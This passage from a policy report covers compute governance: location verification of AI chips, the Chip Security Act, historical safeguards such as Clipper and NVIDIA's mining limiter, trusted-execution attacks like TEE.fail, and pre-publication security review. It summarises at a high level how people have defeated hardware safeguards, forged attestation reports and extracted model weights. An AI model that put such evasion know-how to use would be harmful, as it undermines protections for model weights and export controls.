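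Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each with two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They did this by adding up the differences between fingerprints at every position and picking the recorded fingerprint with the smallest total. Using a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 percent. When they took the better match of two runs, they made no mistakes, but with so few chips the lower bound of the interval is still 98.5 percent. At that rate, checking 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 errors. Most would probably disappear on a second try, but it is also harder to tell 100,000 chips apart than 24.

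The program's running time is a more serious difficulty. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the signal's journey. If an owner sped up the chip so that it finished 1 percent early, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of 2,900 km in fiber. Tee and Happel recognize this danger. They have not yet ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip quickly enough to answer for it, or tested whether fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or travels. Recording enough seeds would also take time. If a chip had to answer once a day for five years, with a new seed each time and eight recorded runs per seed, the manufacturer would spend nearly 12 hours measuring it before sale.

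One proposal is to develop many different fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler who defeated all the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one. The method is a promising backup to keys, but nobody is close to using it for enforcement.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough study of the options is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods are inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip remotely, including satellite navigation, pings, and inferring its position from the networks it connects to.

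Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions to estimate how many diverted chips pings and inspections would each find per dollar. Tavenner reports that inspections did not outperform pings in any scenario. Inspectors have to visit every site, whereas a network of landmark servers can check additional chips at little extra cost.

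CSET therefore prefers a central ping system, with inspectors following up suspicious cases. A single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) would have to keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise, a chip that stopped responding might go unnoticed, because nobody would be responsible for checking. CSET also wants an independent organization certified by BIS to run the servers, since a company that sells the chips has a conflict of interest. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, and BIS could require the best ones after a trial period.

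Cost estimates have become less optimistic. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". A central register, independent operators and inspectors who follow up leads all cost more than software that answers pings.

CSET expects location verification to give investigators leads when checks fail and to make smugglers spend money on evading it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra cost might deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The researchers also warn that location verification has significant shortcomings, which they believe have received too little attention.

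CSET puts the accuracy of location pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers, so a chip could move from an approved company to an unapproved one across town and still pass the check. A ping also does not show who is using the chip, and a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or crate cannot respond to one. By the time such a chip misses a check, it may already have crossed the border, so CSET describes the system as a source of leads and does not expect it to stop smuggling by itself.

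### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that does some of this. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centers. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is free, and until recently it was entirely optional.

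On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate appearance, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. NVIDIA said it aimed to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The neoclouds could use the location data to satisfy BIS auditors.

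NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. This shows a company can monitor chips on a large scale, but the number is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA has set no start date for the requirement and has not said what happens to neoclouds that refuse. The signed reports that make the data hard to fake work only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The requirement applies to companies that deal with NVIDIA openly, so a smuggler who diverts chips before they reach such a company will not install the software, and the chips' absence is a clue only if someone expected them to appear. NVIDIA's arrangement also lacks the independent operator that CSET recommends.

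### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a legal requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill covered high-performance AI chips in two categories of the US export control list. The bill would have required exporters to equip these chips with "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

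The bill defines these mechanisms broadly. In the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and both pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site qualify. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that any one of the listed options would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has diverted the chip, but only as far as practicable and with techniques feasible when the act becomes law. This wording seems to exclude GPU fingerprinting for now.

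The deadlines have grown longer since the first version:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
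| Stronger mechanisms on exported chips | Mandatory if the assessment finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If Congress passed the March version in December 2026, chips would need basic mechanisms by December 2027, and stronger ones might not follow until late 2030.

Rehman, who supports the bill but has no legal background, considers this far too slow and suspects that industry pressure caused the delay. The Commerce Department could act before the deadlines, however. Rehman's criticism of the bill's "periodic" audits is stronger, because a company that could predict them could borrow chips to fill empty racks or move incriminating equipment out before inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors visit at short notice for this reason. Rehman also objects that the bill allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user but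 does not require it to. CSET's preferred system could not work without such a record.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposes the bill for the opposite reason. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled that NVIDIA's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." His account comes from an interview in MIT Technology Review, summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

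Foster has an interest in showing that his bill is workable, but NVIDIA's own conduct supports him. Less than three weeks after his interview, the company made location verification a condition for a whole class of foreign customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The association's claim that the technology is untested is stronger, because the customers who have used Fleet Intelligence so far did so voluntarily and had little reason to cheat.

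Cost is another possible objection. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon says that adding location tracking to a $2 microcontroller would have raised its price to $5, largely because programming each one securely requires special rooms and machines. The comparison does not carry over well to AI chips, because they cost thousands of times more and NVIDIA already puts a secret key in each of its AI chips.

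Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. But the bill does not require continuous tracking, and a landmark server can time a reply without any information about the building. The article is more persuasive when it argues that a chip's location does not show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore may be serving a US company's customers in the region, or it may be in a training cluster that an intermediary controls for a client in China.

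Some opponents fear that the bill would lead to remote off-switches, and NVIDIA has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly must not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The group adds that companies, not the government, would show where their chips are, and that data centers without an internet connection could choose audits. These limits make the bill easier for foreign buyers to accept, but they also mean that a smuggled chip would keep working after it fails a check, and investigators would still have to find it.

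Foster plans to go further in 2027 by introducing a bill that would require advanced GPUs to have a license, which the system would verify before they could connect. This would be closer to the expiring licenses that Petrie and others have designed, and it would revive the dispute over off-switches.

Tracking has meanwhile gained support in both chambers. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3, 2026. The House text of the bill, released five days later, would require companies to track their chips, though its deadlines may differ from those of the March version. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within the week. The requirements will become law only if both chambers pass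 the bill and the president signs it, but Congress almost always passes the annual defense bill.

### Location and misuse

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for. Pings verify only location, so they are useful against misuse that requires moving many chips to a place where they are not allowed. A government that cannot buy advanced chips legally may need tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Smuggling that many becomes riskier and more expensive if each chip is supposed to answer a server every day, and one failed check can lead investigators to the reseller behind a whole shipment.

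A buyer with that much money can also rent computing power. A company in Shenzhen can use GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will pass every location check because they have not moved. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that a separate part of the defense bill would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. A buyer can also have chips made under a false name. CSIS reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Location checks on NVIDIA's products would not have revealed those chips.

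Large criminal groups would face the same obstacle as governments only if they tried to stockpile restricted chips in a forbidden country. Most don't need to, since they can run a downloaded model on a gaming GPU or a few rented chips, all in permitted locations.

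## How well chip safeguards hold, and who would control them

Nobody has sold an AI chip with an expiring license or a secure meter, so there is no direct evidence of how long these safeguards would withstand people who want to misuse the chips. Older safeguards offer some guidance. The US government tried to keep access to encrypted phone calls with a chip called Clipper. NVIDIA tried to stop cryptocurrency miners from buying up its gaming cards. Intel and AMD still sell the trusted execution environments that researchers broke in 2025 and again in 2026. Whoever controlled a safeguard that did hold would have power over the chip, and some critics fear that power more than the misuse.

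### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls but still let the US government listen to them. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe the aim as strong security for communications with authorized access for law enforcement and national security. When the government announced the chip in April 1993, companies needed an arms-export license to sell strong encryption abroad, but they could export products containing Clipper freely.

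The system relied on key escrow, in which the government kept a copy of each chip's secret key, split into two shares held by separate agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a packet containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's secret key. Agents with a wiretap would intercept the packet, obtain both shares and decrypt the call. To keep users from leaving the packet out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one.

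Matt Blaze found a way around this check. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the chip's secret cipher, gave him a card with a closely related chip when he was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Labs, and agreed that he could publish his results. In April 1994, a year after the safeguard was announced, he wrote that users could send a packet that passed the check but was useless to the government, and still get full-strength encryption. He needed only the card, an ordinary computer and the chip's standard interface, and did it without opening the chip's tamper-resistant casing.

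The government did not dispute the finding. NIST, the US standards agency, quoted Blaze's estimate in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* of June 2, 1994, that the trick took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a live phone call. It said government researchers had always known that users could disable the access feature, but only by investing "substantial time and trouble". In 1995 the cryptographers Yair Frankel and Moti Yung published another attack, which avoided the delay by working in real time.

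NIST also argued that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. Officials meant this as a defense of the chip, but it was also one of the main objections to it, because criminals had no reason to use encryption that the government could decrypt.

Blaze doubts that his paper killed Clipper. A growing store of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for spies, and Clipper required special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt at almost no cost. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip, a phone device that sold for more than $1,000, and the only significant buyer was the Justice Department. By 1996 the chip was irrelevant. The government tried to revive key escrow under other names. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues,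 1998), a joint report by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, set out the dangers. By the end of the decade officials had given up and relaxed the export rules.

The harm officials had feared was slow to appear. Blaze reports that US investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never kept them from the evidence. He thinks they adapted by getting messages or keys from the computers at either end. His figures predate 2014, when Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default and police complained loudly, so they do not show whether access mattered later.

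### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that NVIDIA had designed for gamers. Miners earn new coins by running one calculation as fast as possible. NVIDIA programmed the GeForce RTX 3060's drivers, the software a computer uses to operate the card, to recognize this calculation and cut its speed by about half. The company explained the limit in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, where it also introduced a separate line of chips for miners, whose business it hoped to keep.

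The RTX 3060's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed within three weeks of the card's release on February 25, through NVIDIA's own mistake. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on March 16 that the company had published a driver without the limit. NVIDIA's public relations director blamed leftover code from internal development, according to TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* The company withdrew the driver, but owners who had already downloaded it could keep it.

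NVIDIA then extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which began shipping in late May 2021. NVIDIA explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that partners would label these cards "Lite Hash Rate" so buyers would know what they were getting. Cards people had already bought kept their full speed.

Outsiders fully defeated this version after about a year. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported in May 2022 that NiceHash, a mining software company, could remove the limit completely on some cards. Later that month, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) described an update that recovered 90 percent of the lost performance on the two cards with NVIDIA's newest version of the limit. A miner needed only a card and NiceHash's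 software.

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that NVIDIA dropped its limit on cryptocurrency mining in October 2022 without mentioning the change in the new driver's release notes. A test in PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed the removal. With the new driver, an RTX 3080 Ti mined a close relative of Ethereum at 103 million calculations per second, up from 75 million. The removal hardly mattered by then, because Ethereum had stopped using miners in September and mining the remaining coins did not earn enough to cover the cost of electricity.

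The limiter slowed many miners during part of the boom, though it is unclear how many more cards reached gamers as a result. It helped that the limiter was needed only until mining stopped being profitable. Its task was also easier than that of a chip meant to restrict AI use, because it had to recognize only one well-known calculation.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments are supposed to protect data even from the company that runs the server. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the server can defeat this protection. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses a device costing less than 50 euros to extract protected data from servers with Intel and AMD processors. It also bypassed defenses that the two companies had added after a 2024 attack. Another team,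 from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published WireTap, a similar attack on Intel processors.

Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. On October 28, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers announced TEE.fail, which works on the newer type and therefore on the latest protections. Earlier researchers had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Intel launched the first affected processors in January 2023, so its protection on the newer memory lasted less than three years.

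TEE.fail also undermines the protection of AI models. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could extract the keys that sign attestation reports and use them to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that AI software would run without protection. A forged report could trick an AI company into sending its model's decryption key to a machine whose owner could then read the weights.

Intel said in its security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that it still does not promise that its products will resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position. Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness, which neither company could fix with a software update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that removing it would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor. The same paper notes that these attacks require physical access to the machine, so well-guarded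 data centers are safer.

More attacks followed in 2026. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a small, cheap device that an attacker can install in minutes. Earlier devices for the newer memory were easier to notice because they were bulky and slowed the server down, but this one runs at full speed. An attacker can use it to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, and to forge attestation reports on Intel's. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing.

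Researchers have also broken AMD's protection without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that could let a dishonest cloud company read and alter a customer's protected data and forge attestation reports. It worked every time the researchers tried it. *Mior* (September 2026) presents another software-only attack with similar results. These findings are more damaging to AMD than the physical attacks because its product is meant to keep out dishonest cloud companies.

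SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an internet connection. All seven failed to stop an attacker from diverting the connection, so a customer could check a genuine server and then send data to a compromised one. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately, among others.

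Security experts disagree about how much the physical attacks matter. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) argues that they confirm chipmakers were right to exclude physical attacks from their promises. In this view, customers have to trust the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware, but need not trust the software it runs. Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is the very threat these products are supposed to resist.

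Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security promises. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings and would lose its customers if its staff attacked them. It is much less reasonable for most governance proposals, in which the suspected cheat owns the chips and is most likely to try a physical attack.

Chipmakers can build stronger protection when customers will pay for it. On November 12, 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. But these chips go into embedded equipment, not the servers that train leading AI models.

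### Six reasons to doubt AI chips

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic case against relying on chip security, though they would like it to work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they studied how rival states could check that each was following agreed rules on large-scale AI. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and listed six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips.

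| Reason for doubt | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have defeated the security features of leading companies, though some products have improved |
| Poor security practices | Chipmakers seldom ask leading outside experts to attack their designs, and most fast chips lack a separate module reserved for security |
| Speed against security | Security can slow a chip or delay its release, so makers have a commercial reason to neglect it |
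| Untrusted supply chains | A state may not trust the companies that design and manufacture its rival's chips |
| Untrusted surroundings | The suspected cheat may control the building and the network where the chips run |
| Little chance of repair | Makers usually cannot fix flaws in hardware after manufacture |

Baker and colleagues treat the first two as problems with current and past products that chipmakers could correct, and the other four as inherent. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies, and note that NVIDIA had no program that paid outsiders to report flaws. In contrast, they note that ways to bypass the iPhone's restrictions were common in the early 2010s, but the publicly known ones now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

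Their experts often recommended a separate security module because a simple part is easier to secure than a whole GPU. Yet one expert said researchers had broken every such module they could obtain. Baker and colleagues conclude that safeguards built into AI chips will probably have unfixable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. They allow that existing features might prove secure enough, but the attacks of 2025 and 2026 make that less likely.

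### Making evasion costly or visible

Supporters reply that chip safeguards do not have to be unbreakable. NIST made an early version of this argument when it said that getting around Clipper took time and trouble. A safeguard can reduce misuse if evading it takes more effort or money than the misuse is worth, or if someone is likely to notice the evasion.

The cost argument looks weak for large operations. Suppose that evading a safeguard required a $1,000 device and three minutes of work for each eight-GPU server, which is roughly what TEE.fail requires. Evading it on 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers, would take $12.5 million and 625 hours of labor. The GPUs themselves would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, so evasion would add about 0.4 percent to the bill. A well-designed license might be much harder to defeat, but evading it would have to cost hundreds of times more before the expense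 mattered to a government.

The effort needed to evade a safeguard also depends on whether each evader has to repeat the work. NiceHash's engineers had to find a workaround only once for each card model, and any owner of that model could then download it. An attack that needs a device in each server does not spread so easily. Chip designers can therefore gain something by blocking software attacks, even if they cannot stop a determined owner from modifying the hardware.

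Detection is more promising, because an operation with 100,000 chips needs many people and a lot of electricity. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses features of the chips themselves, another would attach devices to the cables between chips, and a third would measure a data center's power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. A violator would have to defeat all six at once. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends largely on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

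Scher and Thiergart doubt that current AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, but they argue that inspectors with access to a data center can often make up for weak technology. Seals and cameras could reveal that an owner had opened a server, even if the chip inside were easy to tamper with.

But detecting a theft of model weights afterward does little good, because the thief can keep copies indefinitely. The money at stake may also far exceed the cost of a device. Safeguards for weights therefore have to prevent theft, and the best protection at present is probably to run valuable models only in data centers that outsiders and individual employees cannot tamper with.

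### The case against locked hardware

In the early 2000s, a group of companies including Microsoft and Intel wanted to put a security chip into every personal computer, a plan known as trusted computing. The chip would record which software the computer had started and prove it to others, much as attestation does on AI chips today. Critics feared what would happen if this worked, because companies could then refuse to send music or documents to a computer whose owner had changed its software.

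Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer and critic of key escrow, argued in a widely read FAQ that trusted computing would transfer control of a computer from its owner to whoever wrote its software. A software company could use that control to lock in customers, and a court or government could have documents deleted from other people's machines. He also imagined a US president with one red button to launch missiles at China and another to switch off every PC there.

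Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing" in a 2002 essay, because the computer would obey someone other than its owner. The writer and activist Cory Doctorow broadened the argument in a 2011 talk. He said that nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones a lawmaker dislikes, and that companies can only make an ordinary computer with hidden software that watches the owner and interferes. That software has to resist the owner's attempts to find or remove it. He expected many industries to follow the music and film companies in asking for such controls.

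These fears have come true only in part. Windows 11 requires a security chip, but the owner of a PC can usually still install another operating system. Game consoles and iPhones are closer to what the critics described, because their makers decide which software may run. AI chips already have some of the same features. A GPU with secure boot, for example, accepts only firmware NVIDIA has signed. Adding a license would let an outside authority decide whether the chip worked at all.

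Safeguards that apply only to data centers with very large numbers of chips would leave most people's computers alone. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. But whoever controlled the safeguards would still have considerable power over those operations. They could favor some companies over others, or threaten to shut down a country's hospitals and banks if those came to depend on AI.

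### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

China raised a similar concern in 2025. On July 31, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged risks of a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, which led to the Chip Security Act, and the regulator cited those calls. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and NVIDIA denied there was one.

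On August 5, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, said in a statement that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that any secret way in would sooner or later help hackers and hostile states, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. He compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. Features that let people find or erase a lost phone are different, he said, because the owner chooses to use them.

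NVIDIA had a commercial reason to say this, because it was trying to keep its Chinese customers. Its record also does not fully match the statement. In 2021 it sold cards that detected a lawful use and deliberately slowed it, although it told buyers about the limit. But Reber's motives do not affect his main technical argument, which is that if one key could disable millions of chips, a thief who stole it could disable them too.

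The H20 dispute also shows that a chipmaker can lose trust over a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. Chinese officials could not easily check NVIDIA's denial because the company keeps most of its designs secret. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's confidential computing system as highly complex and hard to inspect.

### Open designs, shared keys and reports without a veto

Publishing the design would let buyers look for hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states use identical monitoring devices that are as simple as possible, with open designs that both sides have checked. Each side could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and watch the factory that makes them. This would be a clear improvement on Clipper, whose cipher the NSA kept secret until 1998. The approach is practical mainly for small separate devices, because NVIDIA is unlikely to publish the design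 of a leading GPU, and checking billions of transistors against a published design is still an unsolved research problem.

Dividing control among several parties would make it harder for any one of them to abuse it. Clipper's designers divided it between the two agencies, but both belonged to the same government, so this did little to reassure people who distrusted that government. If FlexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor, required five of seven parties to sign each change to its rules, any three could block a change.

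The power to block is also dangerous if chips need regular updates to keep working. If three parties refused to sign, every chip could eventually stop working, including their own. Permanent permissions for basic uses would limit the damage, but no arrangement of keys completely avoids the problem, because those who can withhold approval have power over any chip that needs it to keep working.

Another option is to let outsiders monitor chips without giving them the power to stop the chips. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, chips would need licenses, but the country that owned them would issue the licenses itself. The other side could watch the few chips authorized to issue licenses, so it would know how many there were. An enemy might still sabotage the issuing chips, so the owner would want spares in a secure place.

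Chips that send reports raise fears of espionage rather than shutdown, but they can reduce those fears by revealing very little. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, the UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to test a model's safety while keeping sensitive material confidential. The participants had agreed to cooperate, so the pilot didn't need a kill switch.

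Reporting is the easiest of these functions to defend against critics of trusted computing, as long as owners know what their chips report and to whom. But a chip that only reports would keep working for an owner who ignored the rules. Governments would have to respond with inspections, fines or sanctions, as they do to other violations, and these work better against companies and states than against anonymous criminals.

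### Chips that no new design can reach

A new safeguard does not cover chips already sold, and NVIDIA's 2021 mining limit didn't either. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Governments could attach monitoring devices to some older AI chips, but only if the owners let them into the building. Otherwise they would have to wait for the chips to become obsolete.

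Most proposals leave out consumer gaming cards because limiting AI on them would require monitoring or controlling millions of private computers, which is what Anderson, Stallman and Doctorow warned against. Manufacturers can restrict what people do with these cards, at least for a while, as the mining limiter showed.

Other countries can also make chips without the safeguards, or with safeguards they control themselves. Opponents of the Clipper chip made this point in the 1990s, predicting that foreign companies would sell phones with strong encryption and no government access. Huawei, NVIDIA's main Chinese rival, has its own version of confidential computing, and US law cannot oblige it to add an American license check. Tighter restrictions on the chips Washington controls give foreign buyers more reason to choose Huawei's. Applying safeguards to both American and Chinese chips would take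 an agreement between the two countries, and each would then have to trust the safeguards in the other's chips.

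## How a pre-publication security review works

Checking research for security risks before publication needs no new hardware, so a university or company could start immediately, but AI research has no standard procedure for it. Conferences check papers for ethical problems in general, and companies run internal reviews but seldom publish the details. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gives advice on what a fuller system would need. The Partnership is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

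### From trigger to decision

Suppose a university team has found a cheap way to imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, which both film studios and fraudsters could use. No panel could read every AI paper, so someone first has to notice that this one needs a security review. Partnership on AI lists warning signs, including techniques that make an activity vastly easier to scale up and research that lets machines impersonate people. The team's method shows both, so the team or its supervisor should refer the paper to a panel.

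The Partnership wants research leaders to raise these questions as early as possible, while a team can still change the project. But the danger is often easier to see once the program exists. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed language technology researchers. Those who considered misuse did so mainly while choosing a project and writing it up, and less often after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues therefore wrote a short checklist that also prompts researchers to consider misuse at the later stages.

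The Partnership says the panel should be separate from the scientists who judge the paper's quality, because predicting harm takes different expertise. For the voice program, the panel might include a speech researcher, a fraud investigator and someone who runs telephone security at a bank. The authors know the work best and would answer the panel's questions, but the panel should not rely on their account alone. If authors learn that describing risks frankly gets papers rejected, they will start leaving the risks out.

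The panel can then do more than approve or reject publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the options into what to release, when, and to whom. They point out that researchers already make such choices for practical and commercial reasons, since few publish everything another team would need to repeat their work easily.

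| Decision | What happens to the voice program | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | The paper, code and trained model go online | Fraudsters can use it at once |
| Delay | Everything goes online once banks have changed their telephone checks | Another team may publish first |
| Omit details | The paper reports the result and the danger but leaves out the code and key steps | Skilled imitators can fill the gaps, and other scientists cannot fully check the work |
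| Share with selected people | Banks and approved researchers receive the code under conditions | Someone has to vet them, and copies may leak |
| Withhold | The team publishes nothing | Most defenders get no warning |

A panel can combine these options. For example, it might give banks the code now, publish a paper without the code in three months, and release the rest later.

Authors who agree to wait risk losing credit to a rival, a fear that the Partnership also reports. A journal could protect them by recording the date it received the paper and printing that date on publication. Authors can also protect themselves by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the paper's contents, but changing one letter of the paper would change the hash. When the authors later release the paper, anyone can recompute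 the hash and confirm that they had written the paper by the earlier date. Either method would settle who was first, but a doctoral student would still have no publication to show an employer, so universities and funders would have to count work that a panel has held back.

Authors also need a way to contest the decision. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, shows them its ethics reviews while they can still reply. In the rare cases where it rejected a paper for gross ethical violations, it gave the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit, according to NeurIPS (2026). A security panel with power to withhold work would need something stronger, such as an appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. Each restriction could also expire on a set date unless the panel justifies an extension.

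### Attackers' gain and defenders' gain

The hardest part of a review is judging whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this judgment into smaller questions. It covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. Other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, may justify publishing a result even when it helps attackers more.

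Attackers gain little from a paper if they already have the knowledge, could discover it themselves or could get it from one another. They also gain little if using it requires expensive equipment and years of training that they lack, though some papers contain everything an attacker needs. Knowledge meant for defense can also help attackers. For example, a published program for detecting fake voices lets a forger test fakes against it until one passes.

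The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have made the discovery themselves. A large intelligence agency may already have its own voice program, and a petty thief cannot turn a page of equations into software. A gang with two good programmers can, so it gains a great deal. Publishing the code as well would bring the petty thief into the zone. Publishing the weights would help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

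Similar questions apply to defenders, who must also be able to act on the knowledge. A warning is redundant if everyone already knows about the danger, and it is of little use if no good defense exists or if the defense would cost too much to introduce.

| Question | Publication favors attackers when | Publication favors defenders when |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have the knowledge anyway? | Defenders have it and attackers do not | Attackers have it and defenders do not |
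| Who can use it? | The paper contains all that an attack requires | An attack requires much more than the paper |
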